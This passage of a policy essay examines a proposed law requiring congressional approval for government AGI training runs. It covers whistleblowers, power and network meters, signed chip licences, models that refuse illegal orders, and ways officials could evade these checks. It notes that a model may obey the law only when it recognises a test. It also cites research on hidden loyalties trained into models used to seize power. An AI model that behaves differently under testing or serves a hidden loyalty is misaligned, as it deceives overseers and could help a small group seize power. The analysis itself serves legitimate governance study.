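> (9) Anyone covered by clause (a) who knowingly orders, begins or continues such a run or deployment commits a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors may bring charges within 12 years of the crime.

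Twelve years is longer than any President can serve, so a later Attorney General could bring charges against anyone who had not received a pardon.

### Inspectors general and staff who report

An inspector general investigates an agency from inside, with the power to demand its documents and a duty to report to Congress. Congress's 1987 report on the Iran-Contra affair found that the CIA's internal inspectors seemed to lack the staff or the tenacity to uncover key facts about the Contra operation. Two years later, Congress gave the agency an independent inspector general.

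But the President can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them at once, without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Secretary of Defense can also halt an inspector general's audit on national security grounds, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

Staff can report wrongdoing themselves, but in the intelligence agencies the report passes through officials who may want to stop it. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump was pressing Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged the complaint credible and urgent, so the acting director of national intelligence had seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. He held it back because the Justice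 Department advised that the law did not cover the President's conduct. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, but they received it more than three weeks late. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

The illustrative bill removes the official in the middle:

> (10) Any employee of an agency or contractor may report a suspected violation of clause (a) directly to any member of Congress or to the independent evaluator, and the report may include classified facts. An inspector general who receives such a report must send it to both houses within seven days, and no other official may delay it. Nobody may punish a person for making a report in good faith or for refusing to work on a run that clause (a) forbids.

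Administrations have long claimed control over what classified information their employees give Congress, so they would probably object to this paragraph. The objection is weaker than usual because every member may already read the annex. An engineer's report could also be useful if it said only that a large run was under way without a submission number.

Protection does not help if staff avoid finding out what is happening. Elliott Abrams, the State Department official responsible for Central America, said he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions". The bill therefore needs to require some people to ask what is happening.

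### Contractors, cloud providers and meters

Contractors and cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are well placed to ask whether a large training run is legal, because it cannot begin without the chips and electricity they supply. After the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency asked telephone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. Qwest refused because it doubted that the request was legal, while larger companies reportedly agreed. Customers sued the companies that had helped, but Congress granted those companies immunity in 2008. A cloud provider might therefore see helping the government as safer than refusing.

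> (11) Nobody may supply an agency, or a person acting for one, with computing for a training run of more than 10^24 operations without recording either the number of the joint resolution that approved the run or a sworn statement by a named official that the run needs no approval. An order under the Defense Production Act does not excuse a supplier from this rule. A supplier that knowingly breaks this rule may not receive federal contracts for five years.

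Losing contracts may deter a company more than a fine would. The exclusion would probably survive a pardon if courts saw it as protecting the government from an unreliable supplier rather than as punishment. But if only three companies can do the work, an administration will be reluctant to exclude one of them.

Officials can lie in a sworn statement, so Congress also needs a measurement that does not depend on them. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 of the chips from 2024 used in the earlier examples, running for 90 days. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run uses nearly 10 million kilowatt-hours. Congress can therefore use readings from a meter on a site's power line to calculate an upper limit on how much training the site could have done.

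A power meter cannot distinguish training from weather forecasting or from answering questions with a finished model. A laboratory that draws 100 megawatts for permitted work could hide a 10^25 run in less than 5 percent of its supply. Meters on the network between chips would be more informative, because training makes thousands of chips exchange updates constantly, whereas a finished model can usually answer questions on a few chips at a time.

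In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter check. The chips would occasionally save a small record of the model they were training. Inspectors would choose some of these records at random, repeat short stretches of the training that the laboratory had declared, and compare the results. If the laboratory had secretly trained a different model, the results would not match. Inspectors would still have to know where all the chips were.

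> (12) Any site that performs computing for an agency and could complete 10^25 operations in 90 days must have power and network meters that its operator cannot alter. The independent evaluator reads the meters every week and reports any unexplained use to both houses.

### Who could hold a release key

A release key would prevent an illegal run from starting, whereas a meter reveals the run after it has started. The key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign a digital licence, which specifies how many operations the chips may perform. The chips check the signature before they join a large run and stop when they have used up the allowance. Without a licence, they might exchange data at full speed only in groups of 1,000. A run of 10^25 operations on one group would take 289 days.

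Congress might want its own officer, the Comptroller General, to control whether the government can train or deploy AGI. The main obstacle is *Bowsher v. Synar*, which held that Congress cannot give the job of carrying out the laws to an official it can remove. The 1985 budget law in that case had the Comptroller General calculate spending cuts, which the President then had to order. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution only for specified reasons, such as inefficiency, but the Supreme Court found that even this limited power put the office under Congress's control. Chief Justice Burger wrote that interpreting a statute in order to implement it is "the very essence of 'execution' of the law".

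Defenders of the idea could reasonably answer that, in the simplest cases, the key's holder only checks whether a joint resolution has become law, which takes almost no judgement. But the holder would also have to decide whether the planned run matched the limits in the annex, and that looks much more like the interpretation Burger described. Giving the key to a committee of members of Congress would not avoid the constitutional problem. In 1991 the Court struck down a board of nine members who could veto decisions about Washington's airports.

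The Secretary of Commerce could lawfully hold the key but would answer to the President, who could dismiss a Secretary who refused to sign. A custodian chosen by a court would be more independent. The Constitution lets Congress give courts the power to appoint lesser officers, and in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Supreme Court accepted a prosecutor whom judges had appointed. *Trump v. Slaughter* has made that precedent less secure, and the government would argue that guarding a computer is not a court's business. The bill requires both signatures:

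> (13) A computing cluster that the government owns or controls may not perform a covered run without a licence signed by both the Secretary of Commerce and a custodian appointed by the federal district court in Washington. Both must sign within one day after a joint resolution approving the run becomes law. The licence also covers repeat runs of the same size for a year. Using a finished model does not require a licence.

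The last sentence answers an objection the armed forces would certainly raise, that a fault or a stubborn custodian could switch off a weapon during a war. Clause (f) never permits emergency training, so the key needs no emergency override.

An owner who physically holds a lock can often defeat it. American nuclear missiles have had code locks since the 1960s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept one code set to eight zeros for years so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. A laboratory could likewise alter its chips' software or buy chips without the lock. That would take time and involve more engineers, any of whom could report it under paragraph (10).

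### Models that refuse illegal orders

Lawrence Walsh, the prosecutor in the Contra case, concluded that when a President sets out to evade the law, subordinates have a duty to resist. AI may soon do much of those subordinates' work, as Claude already does at Anthropic. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require AI agents in government to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. They use the term "AI henchman" for a system that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user.

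*Law-Following AI* suggests that an agency should have to show that an AI system follows the law before being permitted to deploy it. It also raises the possibility of technical barriers to keep AI henchmen off large computing clusters. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain that the case for prevention is strongest for government because immunity and the prospect of pardons weaken punishment after the fact, and an AI system does not fear prison.

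Clause (a) is easier for a model to follow than most laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to AI. It is simpler to check whether a joint resolution has approved a particular run, and the answer is public. A coding model ordered to launch the run could ask for the resolution's number, look it up, and stop if no such resolution exists.

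A determined laboratory has several ways around this. Its computers may have no connection to the internet, so the model would have to rely on whatever copy of the law the staff provided. Managers could divide the work into pieces that each look harmless. They could also retrain the model to obey them. Even without such tampering, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into a model, and a model that recognises a test may obey the law only during the test.

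A secret Justice Department opinion that the Act was unconstitutional would be a harder case, because a model given the opinion would have to choose between the government lawyers' reading and its own. The workshop's participants had not settled how strictly such systems should obey the law or how they should interpret it. A model that overruled the government's lawyers would be using a power that voters never gave it. Clause (f)(8) makes the choice easier, because the model would only have to check that Congress had received the opinion and that seven days had passed.

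> (14) An AI system that does substantial work on training for an agency must refuse to help with a run that clause (a) forbids. The independent evaluator must test this with realistic false orders and report the results to every member of Congress.

Refusal by AI is a useful addition as long as people can still refuse too. If the staff shrank to a dozen loyal officials, the law would depend on a model that those officials could retrain.

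### Moving the run elsewhere

The Contra operation moved from an agency that the law named to a private company funded with foreign money. Clause (c) already covers a company that an agency pays or directs, but not one that acts on a hint. For example, an official might tell a chief executive that the President would be grateful for a certain model, and the company might receive a contract a year later.

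An agency could also try to get around the veto by asking a friendly government to train the model in its own country, for example at the very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. Congress can forbid American officials to make such a request, although it cannot forbid a foreign government to train a model on its own territory.

Congress has legislated against such requests before. In August 1985 it barred the administration from giving certain foreign aid or selling arms on condition that the recipient helped the Contras. The 1987 committees recommended that asking a foreign country or a private citizen to carry out a covert action should itself count as covert action. Since 1991 the President has had to state in the written approval of any covert action whether an outside party will take part.

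If an ally trained a model on its own initiative and offered it to an American agency as a gift, no American official would have broken the law. The agency would still need Congress's approval to use the model for military, police or research purposes if it outperformed every model on public sale.

### Relabelling the run

In June 1985, two months after the House rejected military aid, it voted 248 to 184 for $27 million in non-military aid to the same rebels (Los Angeles Times' *The House*). Representative Edward Boland, who had led the effort to cut off the money, called humanitarian aid "a fig leaf", because private groups would keep paying for weapons. A laboratory could similarly describe a covered run as safety research, maintenance of an old model or a contribution to medicine.

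Such a label might even be accurate, since one model can do all these things. Clause (c) therefore applies based on the number of operations in a run, regardless of its purpose. The laboratory could still dispute whether several smaller jobs were one run, and the evaluator would need the network records to tell.

### Approval after the fact

In early December 1985 Reagan signed a document meant to authorise a shipment of missiles to Iran that had taken place in November. Poindexter destroyed it a year later because, he testified, it would have embarrassed the President. The 1991 law forbids the President to approve a covert action that has already occurred.

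Congress cannot place the same limit on a future Congress, which may legalise a finished training run if it wants to. The temptation would be strong if the model were better than anything a rival had. Officials who expected forgiveness would have less reason to ask first. The bill can at least make forgiveness harder to get:

> (15) (A) No officer or employee may ask, encourage or help any person or foreign government to carry out a run or deployment that clause (a) would forbid an agency to carry out.
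>
> (B) The name, purpose or classification of a run or deployment does not affect whether this Act covers it.
>
> (C) If a run or deployment begins unlawfully, the timetable in clause (e) does not apply to any resolution approving it. Officials must seal the model as paragraph (7) describes, without waiting for a court order. Approval cancels a penalty only if the resolution expressly says so.

If the President asked Congress for approval before training a model, both houses would have to vote within 30 days, and approval would need only a simple majority in each. A request made after training would not get this timetable, so it would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and the model would stay sealed in the meantime.

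## Whether Congress is the right body to decide

The case for giving this decision to Congress rests on three claims. A choice that could shift power permanently needs broad consent, hundreds of members are harder to capture than a few officials, and a public vote lets voters see who is responsible.

### Consent, capture and responsibility

The Constitution already requires wide agreement for some decisions that are hard to undo. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. Deploying an AGI that let the government stop relying on soldiers and civil servants could be harder to undo than either, because later elections might no longer remove the people who controlled it.

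A joint resolution is a weak form of consent, because one party can supply every vote it needs and the 26 least populous states, with less than a fifth of the population, elect 52 senators. A two-thirds rule would require support from both parties, but it would also let 34 senators block any training run. If Congress stops the government, a company may build a similar system without anyone having voted for it. The argument from consent is therefore strongest for systems that would serve the army and the police, since no company commands those forces.

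The argument about capture draws on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, which describes two routes to seizing power besides replacing staff who might refuse orders. Somebody could secretly train a loyalty into one model, which might pass it on to the models it helps build. Or a small group could keep the strongest system to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than its opponents.

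The study recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, audit them for hidden loyalties, and share strong capabilities among several independent groups. It also recommends that governments require these safeguards, build technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy military AI from more than one supplier. No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The study advises against a single centralised project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

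None of this requires a vote on each training run, but a vote would let members insist on it. The vote helps most against exclusive access, because officials would have to describe the system to 535 people outside the project. It helps much less against hidden loyalties, which members could not detect themselves and an evaluator might miss.

Congress's size also protects it better against bribes and threats than against pressure that all its members feel. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, had nine members from each house and a legal right to full information about the nuclear programme. It became one of the programme's strongest advocates. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, an advisory committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission split three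 to two against it. The joint committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed for the bomb, and President Truman sided with him. If the full Congress had voted that winter, it would very likely have approved the programme. Congress is not always the more cautious body, and it might likewise approve AGI training or deployment if it voted soon after a Chinese success.

A recorded vote can hurt a politician years later, as Hillary Clinton's 2002 vote for the Iraq war did when she ran against Barack Obama in the 2008 primaries. Members of Congress know this and often prefer not to vote. In February 2015 Obama asked Congress to authorise the war against Islamic State, which he was already fighting under the 2001 law, and neither house voted on his draft. Clause (a) would prevent a run from beginning while members avoided the question, and clause (e) would force them to answer it. But voters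 can punish a bad decision only if its effects appear before the next election, and a senator may not face one for six years.

### Whether members understand the question

Congress once had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 permanent staff when Congress stopped funding it in 1995 to save a little over $20 million a year. In 1988, after a long dispute with the Pentagon over what could be made public, the office published a study of Reagan's planned missile shield. It warned of a significant chance that the shield's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Members would need a similar kind of judgement about an AGI. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild this capacity. Part of it has returned at the Government Accountability Office, whose science and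 technology team, set up in 2019, grew to more than a hundred people within a few years but has to cover every field of science.

Some evidence suggests that members have missed what matters about AI. In *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety*, Green-Lowe noted that a House task force's 273-page report on AI used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote. A word count is a crude measure, and Green-Lowe ran a group that lobbied for stricter rules. According to a news report on Representative Min's website, Representative Eric Burlison compared one company's factory automation to Star Trek at a private meeting between House members and people from the industry, and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Others voiced concern about models that can hack banks. Ignorance could also lead to needless bans. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated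 AI R&D* warns that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

One reply is that much of the question is not technical. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 National Research Council study, mainly about hazardous chemicals, that distinguished estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. Specialists are suited to estimating the chance that a model will escape control, but whether a one percent chance is acceptable, or whether the police should have the model at all, is a judgement about values that elected members have a better claim to make. The two tasks are hard to separate in practice, because a specialist who fears China may accept weaker evidence of safety.

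Members would still need technical help, and several Democrats want a new committee to provide it. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, a late 2026 proposal from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for a temporary committee of both houses to address the danger of AI automating AI research. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, suggested a Senate select committee with the power and resources to keep up with the technology in a letter released on November 19 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants a bipartisan joint committee and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

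A joint committee would suit the approval requirement well. One group of members and staff could follow the project between votes, and the two houses would not have to learn the same material separately. Given the history of the atomic energy committee, the new committee's members should serve limited terms, as members of the House Intelligence Committee do, and every other member of Congress should keep the right to read the annex. Recruiting staff will be difficult, since House rules cap salaries at a little over $200,000 a year and AI companies pay leading researchers many times that.

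AI could make up some of the shortage. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which government needs experts to manage complicated technology, but their expertise makes its decisions harder for courts, Congress and the public to check. Caputo suggests that AI could explain technical records plainly and point out the assumptions behind a conclusion. A member could question a model about the annex in this way, as long as the model did not come from the project seeking approval.

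### Voting with the President

Legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that Congress restrains a President mainly when the other party controls it. Votes on war largely support their argument. In October 2002, House Republicans voted 215 to 6 and Senate Republicans 48 to 1 to give George W. Bush the authority he requested to attack Iraq, while Democrats were divided. In June 2026, only four House Republicans voted to end the war with Iran.

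Members of Congress sometimes defy a president of their own party. In 2019, 12 of the 53 Republican senators voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration over the border wall. The best example is the defeat of a plan to study a nuclear bomb that could destroy deep bunkers. The Bush administration wanted the study even after Congress lifted the ban on research into small nuclear warheads in 2003. Republicans held both houses, but David Hobson, the Ohio Republican whose subcommittee wrote the nuclear weapons budget, removed the money for 2005. The administration gave up the study in October 2005.

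Hobson could do this because he controlled a stage that the bill had to pass through. Clause (e) of the illustrative bill takes that power away, since a resolution goes to the floor after 15 days whatever a committee thinks. This prevents opponents from obstructing a resolution, but it also removes the quietest way for the President's own party to say no, so sceptics like Hobson would have to vote against the President in public.

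A few sceptics may be enough to block a training run. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024, so if every Democrat had opposed a run, three Republican defectors would have defeated it. Presidents also adjust to the votes they expect. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse, in *While Dangers Gather* (2007), found that Presidents since 1945 began fewer major military operations when the other party held more seats in Congress. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a President might not submit a run that was likely to lose.

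AI does not yet divide the parties as clearly as war does. Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to slow AI development, and another of moderates from both parties who want to speed up its adoption. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, have together pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. These alliances might break down if a President asked Congress for approval and treated the vote as a test of loyalty.

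If one party holds the White House and large majorities in both houses of Congress, a vote would probably not stop a popular President who openly wanted an AGI.

### Deadlock and favours after the 2026 elections

The November 2026 elections created the opposite situation. The Associated Press reported in *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) that Democrats won at least 258 House seats, and Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that they could hold as many as 56 in the Senate. With those numbers, President Trump would need the votes of at least 41 House Democrats and six Senate Democrats to win approval for a training run, even if every Republican supported it and the Vice President broke a tie.

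A disapproval resolution would give the same Democrats much less power than an approval requirement. If Trump vetoed the resolution, they would need 32 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. They would need the same numbers to enact the approval requirement over a veto, so the new Congress will struggle to create the requirement, though it could use it very effectively.

Opponents of a congressional vote could reasonably fear that Democrats would refuse every request, good or bad, to deny Trump a success before the 2028 election. Hickenlooper's letter calls the next two years an "audition" for his party. Congress's recent record on AI is also poor. Van Hollen says the Senate "moves like a glacier". In September 2026 some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress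 stalls on action*.

Answering yes or no to a fixed text by a fixed day is much easier than writing rules for a whole industry, and divided government has produced quick answers to narrower questions. Democrats held both houses in January 1991, when George H. W. Bush asked Congress to support a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Congress voted four days later. Most Democrats were opposed, but 86 in the House and 10 in the Senate gave him his majority. Government was also divided when Congress authorised force in 2001, and when it rescued the banks and approved the nuclear agreement with India in 2008. Each time, enough members of the other party thought the President was right, or feared being blamed for opposing him if he was.

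If they did not think so, the run would not happen, which is how the requirement is meant to work. The harm from a mistaken refusal, like the harm from delay, would depend on whether American companies were still free to train their own models.

Trading votes for favours is harder to prevent than deadlock. After the House rejected the bank rescue in 2008, the Senate added a long list of tax breaks, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows, and the House passed the larger bill. Clause (b)(1) prevents this in the resolution itself, because nobody can add to its text. A President could still promise a data center to a hesitant member's district, and Burlison's question suggests that some members would be interested. Some bargains would improve the project, such as a vote in return for a lower computing limit, but the statute cannot allow those and forbid the rest.

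### Boards, departments and small committees

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes instead that an Act of Congress give binding authority to a civilian-led board of technical experts. The board would approve or refuse the training of a large model at each new compute threshold, and the use of a new model for listed kinds of research. Engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is below a set limit. A supermajority of the board would have to accept the safety case before training began, after initial training on text, before internal use, and each time the model was to be given access to more systems or data.

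Such a board could act within days and could examine a model halfway through its development, which Congress could not do well. But Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic uses to others. A model designed to help its makers stay in power might pass every check if it worked exactly as they intended.

Choosing the experts would be difficult too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A President could therefore find highly qualified nominees who saw little to worry about.

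One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members the President appoints with the Senate's consent. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* an AGI board's members would probably have no protection from dismissal. Dismissing them would not be enough to start a training run, because federal law generally does not let a President put acting members on boards that govern independent agencies. Replacements would need the Senate's consent, except for recess appointments. A friendly Senate would confirm the President's choices, but a hostile one could keep the ban in force by confirming nobody if the statute required a supermajority of all seats, including empty ones.

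A licensing department, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would be easier for the President to control than Congress, because the President could dismiss the secretary and usually name an acting one the same day. The department would be better suited to regulating private companies, because it could write detailed rules and inspect many sites.

A small committee of congressional leaders, perhaps the eight people briefed on the most sensitive covert actions, could meet the same evening and would be less likely to leak. But under *Chadha*, its refusal could not legally stop the President. Its members would also be easy to pressure. In October 2023 eight Republicans joined the Democrats to remove Kevin McCarthy as Speaker, and a leader who blocked a popular President's project could lose the post the same way.

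| Who decides | Who can remove them | Who can overrule them | Would a refusal bind the President? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, by joint resolution | Voters; two-thirds of a house can expel a member | A later Congress, by law | Yes, except where the President has preclusive power |
| Expert board with binding authority | Probably the President | Congress, by law; the President indirectly, with new members | Yes, until the President replaces enough members |
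| Licensing department | The President | Congress, by law; the President indirectly, with a new secretary | Yes, until a new secretary grants the licence |
| Committee of congressional leaders | Their party colleagues or their chamber | The President can ignore them | No |

### A board that finds the facts

An expert board can have binding power or independence from the President, but probably not both. If its decisions have legal force, it belongs to the executive branch, and the President can probably dismiss its members. If it works for Congress, the President cannot dismiss them, but under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), members appointed by congressional leaders may only gather information and advise. A combined design accepts this limit by having the board establish the facts and Congress make the binding decision.

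Congress already does something similar with money. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, and members of both parties complain about its figures but generally use them. For AGI, a board could take charge of the independent evaluator's work through one more paragraph in clause (d):

> (8) The evaluator works under a board of five technical experts in the legislative branch. The two party leaders in each house choose one member each, and those four choose the fifth. For each submission the board must certify the size of the run, the test results and forecasts, and how confident it is in each. Members who disagree must explain why. If the board does not certify a submission within 30 days of receiving the evidence, the submission is complete without the certificate. A certificate neither approves nor forbids anything. Only both houses together may remove a member.

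The 30-day limit stops the board from acquiring a veto by refusing to sign. Publishing disagreements matters because experts differ widely on how dangerous advanced AI is, and a unanimous certificate might hide that. The board could draw on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI office, but it would need to be able to repeat them because the office answers to the President. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to give the office a permanent legal basis, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

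The main danger of the combined design is that members would defer to the board. From 1988 to 2005, Congress closed military bases through independent commissions, which drew up lists that members could reject only as a whole. This stopped members from trading one base for another, and Congress never rejected a list. An AGI certificate could acquire the same authority. A member who voted yes could tell voters that the experts had found no serious problem, although nobody had asked the experts whether the President should have the system.
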